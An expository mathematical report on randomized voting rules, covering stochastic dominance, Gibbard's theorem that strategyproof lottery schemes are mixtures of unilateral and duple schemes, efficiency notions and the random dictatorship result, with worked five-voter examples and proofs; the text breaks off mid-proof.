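# Randomized Voting Rules and Strategyproofness

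## Voting rules that return lotteries

A randomized voting rule takes voters' rankings of a set of alternatives and returns a lottery, which gives each alternative a probability of winning. The winner is then drawn at random according to those probabilities. Economists and computer scientists call the study of such rules probabilistic social choice. In *Rolling the Dice*, a survey of the field, Brandt (2017) traces the practice of choosing by lot to ancient Athens, which selected officials this way and saw it as a hallmark of democracy.

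One reason to use chance is fairness. A voting rule is anonymous if it treats all voters alike, so that exchanging ballots between voters leaves the result unchanged. It is neutral if it treats all alternatives alike, so that swapping the names of two alternatives on every ballot swaps them in the result too. Suppose there are two voters and two alternatives, and one voter wants a while the other wants b. Exchanging the ballots then has the same effect as swapping the names, so an anonymous rule must keep its winner and a neutral rule must change it. No rule that names a single winner can do both, but a lottery that gives each alternative probability 1/2 satisfies both conditions. Most familiar rules, including plurality voting, avoid the problem by drawing lots to break ties.

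The other reason is strategic voting. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that if a deterministic rule picks one winner from ranked ballots and three or more alternatives can win, then either some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting her ranking, or one voter is a dictator who always gets her favourite among the possible winners. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2016), in *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving*, note that a deterministic rule can therefore be strategyproof only if it discriminates among the voters or among the alternatives, and that randomization is a natural way to try to restore fairness. After Richard Zeckhauser opened the study of voting over lotteries, Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, worked out how far randomization can restore fairness while keeping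 a rule strategyproof.

### Ballots, profiles and a five-voter example

Each voter submits a ranking, which orders all the alternatives from best to worst without ties. A profile is the full list of rankings, one per voter. A lottery assigns a probability to each alternative, and the probabilities sum to one. If one alternative has probability one, the lottery is equivalent to choosing that alternative outright. A decision scheme, often called a "social decision scheme", is a function that assigns a lottery to every possible profile. Three alternatives allow six rankings, so a scheme for five voters must specify a lottery for each of 6⁵ = 7,776 profiles. The probabilities can be used to draw a winner or, as Brandt points out, to represent shares of something divisible, such as time or a budget.

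The following profile has five voters and three alternatives.

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 1 | c | a | b |

In a majority vote between a and c, c wins by 3 to 2, with the votes of the two b-supporters and the last voter. It also beats b by 3 to 2, with the votes of the two a-supporters and the last voter. An alternative that beats every other in such pairwise votes is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century Marquis de Condorcet. Here c is the Condorcet winner, although only one voter ranks it first. Alternative a beats b by 3 to 2.

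Some profiles have no Condorcet winner. For example, if three voters have the rankings a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 2 to 1.

### Comparing two lotteries

A ranking shows which of two alternatives a voter prefers, but it leaves open how she would compare a gamble with a sure thing. The standard way to fill the gap is a utility scale, which assigns a number to each alternative. The expected utility of a lottery p is the average of these numbers weighted by their probabilities:

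U(p) = Σ p(x)·U(x), summed over all alternatives x.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a voter's preferences among lotteries satisfy certain rationality conditions, some scale of this kind represents them. A scale fits her ranking if it gives x a higher number than y exactly when she ranks x above y. Many scales fit the same ranking, and they can order lotteries differently.

If a voter ranks a above b above c, her utilities can be scaled so that U(a) = 1, U(b) = t and U(c) = 0, with 0 < t < 1. The uniform lottery, which gives each alternative probability 1/3, has expected utility (1 + t)/3, while getting b for certain has utility t. She therefore prefers the lottery if t < 1/2 and b if t > 1/2. For example, the lottery is better at t = 0.2 (0.4 against 0.2), and b is better at t = 0.8 (0.8 against 0.6). Her preference between the two can't be determined from her ballot,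 because the ballot contains only her ranking.

Other comparisons hold on every utility scale that fits the voter's ranking, and stochastic dominance identifies them. One lottery dominates another for a voter if, for every alternative x, it is at least as likely to yield something at least as good as x. The dominance is strict if at least one of these probabilities is higher. For the same voter, who ranks a first, b second and c third, *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong, 2015) compares the lottery with 2/3 on a and 1/3 on c to the uniform lottery. The first lottery yields a with probability 2/3, and the uniform lottery does so with probability 1/3. Both yield a or b with probability 2/3, so the first lottery strictly dominates.

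Under the same test, neither the uniform lottery nor b for certain dominates the other. The uniform lottery gives a higher chance of a (1/3 against 0), but b for certain gives a higher chance of a or b (1 against 2/3).

The agreement between dominance and expected utility is exact, and a little algebra shows why. For the voter who ranks a, b, c, expected utility can be rewritten as

U(p) = U(c) + [U(b) − U(c)] · p(a or b) + [U(a) − U(b)] · p(a).

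Both square brackets are positive on every utility scale that fits the ranking. So if one lottery's p(a or b) and p(a) are both at least as high as another's, its expected utility is at least as high on every such scale. Each additional alternative adds one bracketed term to the formula.

Conversely, if lottery p is better than lottery q on every utility scale that fits a voter's ranking, then p stochastically dominates q. Gibbard constructs a scale that shows this in the course of a proof. Suppose p does not dominate q, so that for some set X at the top of the voter's ranking, q is more likely than p to yield a member of X, by an amount ε. The scale gives every alternative in X a utility of at least 1 but below 1 + ε, and every other alternative a utility of at least 0 but below ε, in the order of her ranking. Then p is worth less than p(X) + ε, while q is worth at least q(X) = p(X) + ε,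 so she prefers q. Brandt, Lederer and Tausch (2023), in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, give this equivalence as the main attraction of stochastic dominance. An analyst who has only the rankings can use stochastic dominance without guessing anyone's attitude to risk, but it leaves many pairs of lotteries unranked.

### When a lie counts as a gain

A decision scheme is strategyproof if no voter can raise her expected utility by misreporting her ranking, under any utilities that fit her true ranking. Because of the equivalence, this holds exactly when the lottery from her honest ballot dominates every lottery she could obtain with a dishonest one, whatever ballots the other voters cast. A scheme is manipulable if even one voter can gain in one of the 7,776 profiles, under one utility scale that fits her true ranking.

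Such a failure can arise under the Borda count, which gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. In the five-voter example, c has 6 points, a has 5 and b has 4, so c wins. If one of the voters who rank a, c, b reports a, b, c instead, c loses a point and b gains one, leaving all three alternatives with 5. If ties go to the alphabetically first alternative, a wins, and the voter gets her first choice by misreporting her ranking.

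If the tie is broken at random, the lie replaces the certain outcome c with the uniform lottery. Dominance does not rank these two outcomes, because c is her middle alternative. She gains if c is worth less to her than the midpoint between a and b, and loses if it is worth more. Gibbard's definition requires only that a gain be possible, so the Borda count with random tie-breaking is manipulable at this profile. Some later authors use weak strategyproofness, which counts a lie as a manipulation only if its lottery strictly dominates the honest one. This lie would not count. Gibbard had argued earlier that it makes no sense to ask whether a rule with ties is manipulable before specifying how to break them, and that a rule that breaks them by chance should be studied as a lottery rule from the start.

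### Gibbard's three examples

Strategyproof schemes do exist. Gibbard opens his paper with three, which he describes as unattractive.

The first rule is the random ballot, which draws one ballot uniformly at random and adopts the alternative ranked first on it. In the five-voter example, two voters rank a first, two rank b first and one ranks c first, so the lottery gives a and b probability 2/5 each and c probability 1/5.

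The second scheme reverses the order of voting and chance. After the ballots are collected, two alternatives are drawn at random and the majority decides between them. There are three pairs here, each drawn with probability 1/3. Alternative a beats b, and c beats both, so the lottery assigns probability 1/3 to a, 0 to b, and 2/3 to c. Later authors call this scheme the randomized Copeland rule, because each alternative's probability is proportional to its number of pairwise victories, counting a tie as half a victory.

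The third scheme uses the random ballot if a coin lands heads and the random pair if it lands tails. For example, the probability of c is 13/30, the average of 1/5 and 2/3.

| Scheme | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ballot | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |
| Majority vote on a random pair | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Coin flip between them | 11/30 | 6/30 | 13/30 |

Under the random ballot, a voter's ranking matters only if her ballot is drawn, and then the alternative she ranked first wins. She can therefore do no better than rank her true favourite first. Suppose one of the voters who rank b, c, a thinks b cannot win and moves c to the top to keep a out, as she might under plurality voting. The lottery becomes a 2/5, b 1/5, c 2/5. Her chance of b has fallen by 1/5 and her chance of b or c is still 3/5, so the honest lottery dominates the new one.

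Under the random pair rule, no ballot affects which two alternatives are drawn. A voter's ranking counts as one vote for whichever of the two she placed higher, so lying about that pair either changes nothing or swings the result to the alternative she likes less. Suppose the same voter tries the manipulation that worked under Borda, moving c to the bottom and reporting b, a, c. A majority still ranks c above b, but a majority now ranks a, her last choice, above c, and the lottery becomes a 2/3, b 0, c 1/3.

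The coin flip between the random ballot and the random pair is strategyproof because both schemes are. A voter's expected utility under the mixture is the average of her expected utilities under the two schemes. A lie could raise that average only by raising at least one of the two, which is impossible when both schemes are strategyproof. Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2022), in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*, give the argument for any two strategyproof schemes and any fixed weights, so a designer with a few such schemes can construct infinitely many more. The weights must be fixed in advance because, if the ballots could influence them, a voter might lie to get the scheme that suits her better.

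### Three meanings of efficiency

A strategyproof rule can still produce bad results. For example, a rule that ignores all ballots and always picks the winner uniformly at random is strategyproof. The usual minimum standard of quality is efficiency, which means that there is no change everyone would welcome. Economists use at least three versions of efficiency for lotteries.

The weakest efficiency condition is ex post efficiency. One alternative Pareto-dominates another if every voter ranks it higher, and a scheme is ex post efficient if it gives probability zero to every Pareto-dominated alternative. The random ballot is ex post efficient because it always picks some voter's top choice, and that voter ranks nothing higher. The random pair is not ex post efficient, as we can see by adding a fourth alternative d to the five-voter example, directly below c on every ballot. Then c Pareto-dominates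 d, but d beats both a and b by 3 to 2, so it wins two of the six possible pairs and has probability 1/3.

SD-efficiency (SD for stochastic dominance) applies to the lottery as a whole. A lottery is SD-efficient if no other lottery stochastically dominates it for all voters, strictly for at least one. This implies ex post efficiency, because moving probability from a Pareto-dominated alternative to the one above it improves the lottery for everybody. The reverse implication fails, as Echenique, Root and Sandomirskiy (2022), in *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice*, show with three voters and six alternatives:

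- voter 1 ranks a, x, b, y, c, z
- voter 2 ranks b, z, c, x, a, y
- voter 3 ranks c, y, a, z, b, x

No alternative here Pareto-dominates another, so every lottery is ex post efficient. But a uniform draw from x, y and z gives each voter her second, fourth or sixth choice with equal probability, while a uniform draw from a, b and c gives each her first, third or fifth. Every voter prefers the second draw under any utility function consistent with her ranking, so the first is not SD-efficient. Picking any one of x, y and z with certainty is SD-efficient, so mixing SD-efficient lotteries can produce one that is not. Strategyproofness, by contrast, is preserved when strategyproof rules are mixed.

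Gibbard used a stricter condition, ex ante Pareto optimality: for every set of utilities that fits the ballots, no other lottery gives every voter a higher expected utility. The random ballot can be SD-efficient without meeting this condition. In the five-voter example, its lottery is a 2/5, b 2/5, c 1/5. A lottery that dominates it for all five voters must give a at least 2/5 (for the a-supporters), b at least 2/5 and c at least 1/5. These minimums sum to one, so no other lottery meets them, and the random ballot's lottery is SD-efficient. Suppose that the a-supporters and the b-supporters all value their first choice at 1, c at 0.9 and their last choice at 0, and that the remaining voter values c at 1, a at 0.5 and b at 0. The random ballot gives each of the first four voters an expected utility of 0.58 and the fifth 0.4. Choosing c for certain gives each of the four 0.9 and the fifth 1.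 All five voters prefer c for certain, so the lottery is not ex ante Pareto optimal.

A lottery fails SD-efficiency only if a single other lottery improves on it for all utilities consistent with the voters' rankings, but it fails Gibbard's condition if another lottery improves on it for any of those utilities.

Papers use similar names for different efficiency properties. Echenique and colleagues use "ex-ante efficient" for what this report calls SD-efficient, and note that others call the same property "ordinal efficiency". Gibbard's "Pareto optimal ex ante" is the stricter condition, which the random ballot violates in the example above. A theorem about "ex ante" efficiency can therefore be true of one property and false of the other, and only the paper's own definition shows which property the theorem concerns.

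## Gibbard's theorem on strategyproof lotteries

Gibbard proved in 1977 that every strategyproof decision scheme combines rules of two kinds. In the first, a single voter decides the outcome, as in the random ballot. In the second, the rule narrows the choice to two alternatives before any votes are counted, as in the random pair.

Gibbard calls a scheme unilateral if its lottery depends on only one fixed voter's ballot, and duple if only two fixed alternatives can ever win. A probability mixture picks one of several schemes at random, each with a fixed probability called its weight. With five voters, the random ballot is a mixture of five unilateral schemes, each with weight 1/5 and each electing a different voter's first choice. With three alternatives, the random pair is a mixture of three duple schemes, each with weight 1/3 and each a majority vote on a different pair. Zeckhauser had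 concluded in 1973 that only variants of the random ballot make voters rank honestly. Gibbard points out that the random pair is a counterexample if Zeckhauser meant schemes that draw from a stock of ballots, with more ballots for a voter's first choice than for her second.

Gibbard first states a weak version of the theorem, that every strategyproof scheme is a probability mixture of schemes that are each unilateral or duple. The converse is false, because unilateral and duple schemes can be manipulable. For example, a unilateral scheme might always elect one particular voter's second choice. If she ranks c, a, b, she gets a by reporting honestly and c by reporting a, c, b. A duple scheme might elect whichever of a and b fewer voters prefer. In the five-voter example, three voters prefer a, so b wins. Any of the three can make a win by moving b above a on her ballot.

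The full version adds two conditions that exclude such components. A scheme is localized if swapping two neighbours on one ballot changes no third alternative's probability. It is nonperverse if raising an alternative on a ballot never lowers that alternative's probability. The theorem is then:

*A decision scheme is strategyproof if and only if it equals a probability mixture of schemes that are all localized and nonperverse, and each of which is unilateral or duple.*

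A scheme is strategyproof if and only if it is localized and nonperverse. Strategyproof schemes are therefore the mixtures of strategyproof unilateral and strategyproof duple schemes. Mennle and Seuken (2015) phrase the theorem this way in *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms*. Brandt and colleagues write only "unilaterals and duples", but they define both terms to include strategyproofness.

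The theorem guarantees that some decomposition has only strategyproof components, but other decompositions of the same rule may include manipulable ones. Brandt and colleagues mention the uniform lottery, which is strategyproof because it ignores all ballots. With three alternatives, it is also the mixture that elects voter 1's favourite with probability 1/3 and otherwise draws one of her other two alternatives with equal probability. The second component is manipulable, since she would do better to rank her favourite lower, but she cannot gain by lying under the mixture as a whole.

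### A rule that fails the test

The random ballot often elects an alternative that few voters like. If 90 voters rank a first and 10 rank b first, b wins with probability 10%. An obvious remedy is to make the probabilities proportional to the squares of the first-choice vote counts, which cuts b's chance to 100/8,200, or about 1.2%.

In the five-voter example, a, b and c have 2, 2 and 1 first-choice votes. The squares are 4, 4 and 1, so the lottery over (a, b, c) is (4/9, 4/9, 1/9). If the voter who ranks c, a, b moves a to the top, the votes become 3, 2 and 0, and the lottery becomes (9/13, 4/13, 0).

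She has only swapped c and a, and b is still last on her ballot, but b's probability has dropped from 4/9 to 4/13. The rule is therefore not localized, although it is nonperverse, since an extra first-choice vote always raises an alternative's probability. Her swap reduced b's share by raising the denominator, the sum of the squares, from 9 to 13. Under the random ballot, the denominator is the number of voters, which no ballot can change.

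To see whether the swap pays, let c be worth 1 to her, b worth 0, and a worth t. Honesty gives her an expected utility of 4t/9 + 1/9, and the lie gives her 9t/13. The lie is better if

9t/13 > 4t/9 + 1/9, that is, if t > 13/29 ≈ 0.45.

So she gains if a is nearly half as good as c, or better, and loses if a is much closer to b. The rule is manipulable because she gains from lying on some utility scales that fit her ranking.

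### Why the two conditions are equivalent to strategyproofness

Gibbard defines "localized" slightly differently. A scheme is localized if the total probability of any set X of alternatives stays the same whenever a voter changes her ballot but X fills the top places both before and after.

This definition is equivalent to the one about swaps. Suppose this definition holds, and let z be an alternative not involved in a swap. The swap doesn't change which alternatives are above z, so their total probability stays the same, and so does the total with z included. The difference between these totals is z's probability, so that doesn't change either. Conversely, suppose the swap definition holds and two ballots have the same set X on top. A series of swaps leads from one ballot to the other without ever exchanging a member of X with a non-member. Each swap can change only the probabilities of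 the two alternatives swapped, which are either both in X or both outside it, so X's total probability stays the same.

The proof of the equivalence has three parts.

Suppose first that a scheme is not localized. Then some voter has two ballots with the same set X on top, one of which gives X a higher total probability by ε. Let her true ranking be the one with the lower total. Give her the utilities from the proof about stochastic dominance, where every member of X is worth between 1 and 1 + ε and everything else between 0 and ε. She then cares almost exclusively about whether the winner comes from X, so she gains by reporting the other ballot.

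In the squared rule, X is {a, c}. Its probability is 5/9 under the honest ballot and 9/13 under the lie, so ε = 16/117 ≈ 0.137. The utilities U(c) = 1.1, U(a) = 1 and U(b) = 0 satisfy the construction. With them, the voter's expected utility is about 0.567 from the honest ballot and about 0.692 from the lie.

Suppose next that a scheme is localized but perverse. Then there is a ballot with x directly above y on which moving y above x lowers y's probability by some ε > 0. No third alternative's probability changes, so x must gain what y loses. A voter who truly prefers x to y can make this swap and gain

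ε · [U(x) − U(y)],

which is positive on every scale that fits her ranking. An example is the rule that draws a ballot at random and elects the alternative in last place. The voter who ranks c, a, b can report c, b, a, which moves a probability of 1/5 from b to a, and she is better off whatever her exact utilities are. A perverse scheme therefore invites lies that pay for every voter with the same ranking, while the squared rule's lie pays only above a threshold.

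Finally, suppose that a scheme is localized and nonperverse. Gibbard turns the honest ballot into an arbitrary lie by a series of swaps. He takes the alternative that the lie ranks first and moves it up to the top one place at a time, then moves the alternative that the lie ranks second up to second place, and so on. For the true ranking c, a, b and the lie b, a, c, the ballots are:

- c, a, b (the truth)
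- c, b, a
- b, c, a
- b, a, c (the lie)

The swaps lift b over a, then b over c, then a over c, each time raising an alternative over one that the voter truly prefers. Because the scheme is localized and nonperverse, each swap can only move some probability δ ≥ 0 from the better alternative x to the worse alternative y. This changes her expected utility by −δ · [U(x) − U(y)], which is never positive, so the lie can't help her.

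With this result, an analyst can check whether a scheme is strategyproof without considering utilities. For five voters and three alternatives, the analyst needs to check only the 38,880 pairs of profiles that differ by one swap of adjacent alternatives on one ballot. In each pair, the third alternative's probability must stay the same, and the probability of the alternative that moved up must not fall.

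Carroll (2011), in *When Are Local Incentive Constraints Sufficient?*, extended the argument to cases in which only some rankings can occur, such as single-peaked preferences, where the alternatives lie on a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from her favourite in either direction. With single-peaked preferences too, if no voter can gain by swapping two adjacent alternatives on her ballot, no voter can gain by any lie. Carroll used this result to argue against proposals to protect voting rules by making a successful lie hard to compute. A voter facing ten alternatives has more than 3.6 million possible lies, but only nine of them are swaps of adjacent alternatives. If the rule is manipulable, one of those nine swaps will succeed in some instances.

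Later work split or merged the two conditions. *Partial Strategyproofness* (2014), a paper on assigning objects to people by lottery, replaces localization with two requirements, one for the objects ranked above the swapped pair and one for those below. Basteck (2025), in *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule*, uses a single condition, probabilistic monotonicity. In voting terms, if ballots change but no voter moves an alternative from below x to above it, x's probability must not fall. Swapping two other alternatives is such a change, and so is undoing the swap, so x's probability must stay the same, which is localization. Raising x is also such a change, but undoing it is not, so x's probability may rise but not fall, which is nonperversity. When voters can have any strict ranking of the outcomes, Basteck's condition is equivalent to strategyproofness.

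### Taking a strategyproof scheme apart

One half of the theorem is now easy to prove. If every component of a mixture is localized and nonperverse, then every component is strategyproof, and so is the mixture. For the other half, Gibbard starts with an arbitrary strategyproof scheme and shows how to find its components.

The coin flip between the random ballot and the random pair is a convenient test case. An analyst who knows only the lottery this rule produces at each of the 7,776 profiles should be able to recover the five voters and the three pairs.

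The recipe uses the effects of single switches. When a voter moves y above its neighbour x, y gains some probability and x loses the same amount, which Gibbard calls the effect of the switch. Suppose the voter who ranks c, a, b moves a above c. Under the coin flip, a rises from 11/30 to 19/30, c falls from 13/30 to 5/30, and b stays at 6/30, so the effect is 8/30. The random ballot contributes 3/30, because a is now her first choice. The random pair contributes 5/30, because the other four voters are evenly split between a and c, so her vote decides.

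The effect of switching x and y depends on the voter's own ballot and on how the other voters order x and y, but not on anything else in the other ballots. Suppose another voter swaps two neighbours on her ballot, w and z, which may include x or y but not both. If y is not one of them, her swap leaves y's probability unchanged, whether or not the first voter has switched x and y. The switch therefore gives y the same gain before and after her swap. If y is one of them, then x is not, and the same reasoning applies to x's loss, which equals y's gain. A series of such swaps can turn any ballot into any other that orders x and y the same way.

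Gibbard then shows that the two influences on the effect simply add up:

effect = (a term for how the voters order x and y) + (a term for the switching voter's own ballot).

For the coin flip, the votes on x and y contribute 5/30 if the other four voters are evenly split and 0 otherwise. Her own ballot contributes 3/30 if x was her first choice and 0 otherwise.

The proof compares two profiles in which the switching voter casts the same ballot but the others order x and y differently. Since unrelated alternatives don't matter, it can assume that all the other voters rank x and y at the bottom. The switching voter moves y to the bottom of her ballot, moves x down next to it, switches them there, and moves both back up, instead of switching them in their original positions.

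When y passes a third alternative, its probability changes by the same amount in both profiles, because the other voters all rank that alternative above y. When x passes a third alternative, y's probability doesn't change. The gap between y's probabilities in the two profiles can therefore change only during the switch at the bottom. So the other voters' opinions about x and y change the effect by the same amount wherever x and y stand on her ballot, and the sum above follows.

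**Each voter's unilateral component.** For each voter k and alternative x, Gibbard asks how much probability x gains because k ranks it where she does instead of last. He takes the minimum of this gain over all possible ballots of the other voters:

dₖ(x) = min [ d(x, with k's ballot) − d(x, with x moved to last place on k's ballot) ].

Here d(x, …) is the probability that the scheme assigns to x. The minimum is the share of x's probability that k controls regardless of how the others vote. Under the coin flip, the minimum for her first choice is 1/10, the probability that the random ballot is used and hers is drawn. It is no higher because the others can vote so that she never decides a majority. The minimum for each of her lower choices is 0. Her component is therefore a dictatorship with weight 1/10.

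These minimum gains form a scheme, with the same total weight whatever k's ballot is. Raising x from last place means switching it past one alternative after another, and the effect of each switch depends on how the other voters order x and the alternative it passes. Each of those voters can place x above any set of alternatives and below the rest, so a single set of ballots can minimize all the effects at once. The smallest total gain is thus the sum of the smallest effects, and dₖ inherits localization and nonperversity from the original scheme.

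Gibbard also separates out a constant part, the probability that each alternative has even when every voter ranks it last. This probability is zero for the coin flip and 1/3 for each alternative in the uniform lottery, so the constant part makes up all of that lottery.

He then subtracts the constant part and all the unilateral components. In voter k's component, the effect of a switch is the minimum effect that the switch can have. This minimum includes the term for her own ballot, so subtracting it removes that term. In what remains, the effect of switching x and y depends only on how the voters order x and y.

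To find the component for a pair y and z, Gibbard moves both to the bottom of every ballot, preserving their order, and finds their probabilities in the remainder. Under the coin flip, y then loses to every alternative except possibly z. Its probability in the remainder is 1/6 if a majority prefers it to z and 0 if a majority prefers z, so the component is a majority vote between y and z with weight 1/6.

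The duple components account for the entire remainder. When x is last on every ballot, the remainder gives it probability zero. We then raise x one switch at a time. When x passes w, its probability changes by the same amount in the remainder and in the component for x and w, and the components for other pairs don't change. The remainder and the sum of the duples therefore agree at every step.

In the five-voter example, the recipe recovers the lottery of the coin flip as follows:

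| Component | Total weight | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorships of the two a-supporters | 6/30 | 6/30 | 0 | 0 |
| Dictatorships of the two b-supporters | 6/30 | 0 | 6/30 | 0 |
| Dictatorship of the c-supporter | 3/30 | 0 | 0 | 3/30 |
| Majority vote between a and b | 5/30 | 5/30 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote between a and c | 5/30 | 0 | 0 | 5/30 |
| Majority vote between b and c | 5/30 | 0 | 0 | 5/30 |
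| Sum | 30/30 | 11/30 | 6/30 | 13/30 |

A unilateral component need not be a dictatorship. Suppose a scheme for three alternatives draws a ballot at random and elects its first choice with probability 2/3 and its second choice with probability 1/3. Each alternative's probability is then proportional to its Borda score, and Gibbard's recipe yields five unilateral components and no duples. Drawing two alternatives at random and letting a randomly drawn voter choose between them produces the same lotteries, but this procedure is a mixture of duples. It can therefore be meaningless to ask how much of a scheme is really unilateral.

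The theorem makes the proofs of some impossibility results short. According to Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, Jean-Pierre Benoît showed in 2002 that no strategyproof scheme always elects an alternative that all but one voter rank first. With at least three voters and three alternatives, this follows from the decomposition. If a mixture gives an alternative probability one, every component must do so too. A duple component for y and z fails when all but one voter rank some third alternative first. A unilateral component fails because it depends on only one voter's ballot. With that ballot fixed, it would have to elect x when the other voters all rank x first and y when they all rank y first.

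According to Lederer, Gibbard's theorem implies that a strategyproof scheme is either unfair to voters or alternatives, or needs a lot of randomization. Gibbard's recipe shows why fairness requires randomization. If a scheme is anonymous, the recipe gives all voters' components the same weight, so with 100 voters none can have a weight above 1/100. If it is neutral, all pairs have the same weight too. Giving one component most of the weight would make the outcome more predictable, but it would favour one voter or one pair.

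### The deterministic theorem as a corollary

Gibbard's theorem on lotteries implies his earlier theorem about deterministic rules. A deterministic rule is a decision scheme that gives some alternative probability one at each profile. If it is strategyproof, it is a mixture of unilateral and duple schemes. Whenever the rule elects x with certainty, every scheme in the mixture must do the same, so each of them is identical to the rule. The rule is therefore unilateral or duple.

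If the rule is duple, at most two alternatives can win. If it is unilateral, a single voter's ballot determines the winner, so she can elect any alternative that can win. If her honest ballot did not elect her favourite among these alternatives, she could submit one that did, and the rule would be manipulable. She therefore always gets her favourite among the possible winners, which makes her a dictator in the sense of the 1973 theorem.

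The components of the mixture must be identical in the deterministic case only because each alternative's probability is 0 or 1. With lotteries, different components can elect different alternatives at the same profile, and power can be divided among many voters and pairs of alternatives. Such a scheme gives Pareto-dominated alternatives zero probability only if every component is a dictatorship, which is the corollary behind random dictatorship.

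### Richer ballots and ballots with ties

The theorem of 1977 concerns ballots that rank all the alternatives without ties. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, showed that in many cases a similar result holds even if voters can say more, for example by scoring the alternatives. He considered procedures in which each voter picks from any finite set of strategies and always has a dominant strategy, one that serves her best whatever the others do. When voters use their dominant strategies, such procedures are again mixtures of unilateral and duple ones.

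The theorem fails when ballots can contain ties, and Gibbard gives a serial dictatorship as a counterexample. A fixed dictator gets her first choice. If several alternatives tie for first place on her ballot, a second voter, whom Gibbard calls the "prime henchman", chooses among them, and a predetermined list settles any ties that remain. Neither voter can gain by lying, because the dictator already gets one of her favourites and the henchman gets the best of the alternatives the dictator leaves tied.

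With three or more alternatives, however, this rule is not a mixture of unilateral and duple schemes. A duple component for x and y would give that pair a positive total probability at every profile, but neither can win when the dictator ranks a third alternative first. A unilateral component belonging to another voter would sometimes elect an alternative outside the dictator's favourites, which the rule never does. The rule would therefore have to be a single unilateral scheme belonging to the dictator, but it isn't, because the henchman's ballot decides between a and b when she ranks them equal first.

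The theorem still applies to a strategyproof rule that allows ties, in the sense that some mixture of unilateral and duple schemes returns the same lottery as the rule on every profile without ties. For the serial dictatorship, this mixture is the dictatorship of one voter.

The deterministic theorem still holds in full when ballots may contain ties. Gibbard proves that allowing ties can't add a possible winner to a strategyproof rule. Suppose x never wins without ties but has a positive probability at some profile with ties. In a profile without ties where everyone ranks x first, x has probability zero. If we replace these ballots one at a time with those of the profile with ties, some voter's replacement is the first to give x a positive probability. If her original ballot was her true ranking and she values x far more than everything else, she gains by submitting the replacement, which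 contradicts strategyproofness. Gibbard uses a similar sequence of ballots to show that a voter who is a dictator on profiles without ties remains one when ties occur.

For lotteries, Gibbard argues that the surviving part is damaging enough. He considers every mixture of unilateral and duple schemes "grossly defective" as a way to make community decisions, and a rule that behaves like one on all profiles without ties already has that defect. This argument depends on his low opinion of the mixtures, which Brandt and colleagues don't share. They regard the 1977 theorem as much more positive than the deterministic one, because the mixtures include the uniform random dictatorship, which treats all voters alike and is already used to allocate private goods.

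## Random dictatorship and the case for a random ballot

Most mixtures of unilateral and duple schemes sometimes elect an alternative when there is another that every voter prefers. With three or more alternatives, the only strategyproof schemes that never do this are random dictatorships, which draw one voter with fixed probabilities and adopt her first choice. Gibbard credits this corollary of his theorem to Hugo Sonnenschein. If the scheme must also be anonymous, every voter must have the same probability of being drawn, which leaves only the random ballot.

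### Proof of the random dictatorship theorem

Random dictatorships are strategyproof and ex post efficient for the same reasons as the random ballot.

To prove that no other scheme has both properties, we start with any scheme that has both. By Gibbard's theorem, it is a mixture of strategyproof unilateral and duple schemes, each with a positive weight.

None of these components can be duple. Suppose one of them always elects x or y, and every voter ranks a third alternative z above both. Ex post efficiency requires x and y to have probability zero, but the duple component still elects one of them. The coin flip between the random ballot and the random pair violates ex post efficiency for this reason. If all five voters in the example move c to the top of their ballots, a still wins with probability 1/6, the chance that the coin selects the random pair and the pair is a and b.

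All the components are therefore unilateral. Suppose voter k ranks x above y, but her component gives y a positive probability. If the other voters change their ballots to rank x above y too, her component gives y the same probability as before, because it depends only on her ballot. But x now Pareto-dominates y, so y should have probability zero. Her component can therefore elect only her first choice, which makes it a dictatorship.

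The proof needs the third alternative z. With only two alternatives, a majority vote (with ties going to a fixed alternative, say) is strategyproof and ex post efficient but isn't a random dictatorship.

Ex post efficiency can be weakened to unanimity, which requires only that an alternative win for certain if every voter ranks it first. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences Under Conditional Expected Utility* (Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan, 2026) states the theorem in this form. Under unanimity, every component must elect x when everyone ranks x first. A duple component can elect only two alternatives, so it fails this condition when everyone ranks a third alternative first. A unilateral component depends on only one voter's ranking, so it must elect x whenever that voter ranks x first, which makes it a dictatorship.

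A random dictatorship never elects an alternative that no voter ranks first, even if many voters like it. Suppose the c-supporter drops out of the five-voter example, leaving two voters who rank a, c, b and two who rank b, c, a. Every random dictatorship then gives c probability zero, even if all four voters think c almost as good as their favourite. By the theorem, a strategyproof scheme that gives c any chance here must give a Pareto-dominated alternative some chance at another profile.

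### Why ex ante efficiency leaves a single dictator

Gibbard's second corollary replaces ex post efficiency with ex ante Pareto optimality, which requires that, for every set of utilities consistent with the ballots, no other lottery is better for everyone. With three or more alternatives, the only strategyproof schemes that meet this condition are dictatorships by one fixed voter.

The random ballot failed this test in the five-voter example when c was worth 0.9 to the a-supporters and the b-supporters. It also fails if c is worth only 0.8 to them and the other utilities stay the same. Each of these four voters then has an expected utility of 2/5 + 0.8/5 = 0.56.

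| Voters | Random ballot | c for certain |
|---|---|---|
| Two a-supporters | 0.56 each | 0.8 each |
| Two b-supporters | 0.56 each | 0.8 each |
| One c-supporter | 0.4 | 1 |

All five would prefer c for certain to the random ballot. If c is worth t to each of the first four voters, they prefer it when t > 2/5 + t/5, that is, when t > 1/2. If t is below 1/2, they prefer the random ballot.

The general proof builds the same situation for any random dictatorship. Like SD-efficiency, ex ante Pareto optimality implies ex post efficiency, so a strategyproof scheme that satisfies it must be a random dictatorship. Suppose more than one voter has a positive weight, and let voter k have weight α, which is then strictly between 0 and 1. Choose three alternatives x, y and z and give the voters these utilities, with all other alternatives below zero:

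- voter k values x at 1, y at more than α, and z at 0
- every other voter values z at 1, y at more than 1 − α, and x at 0

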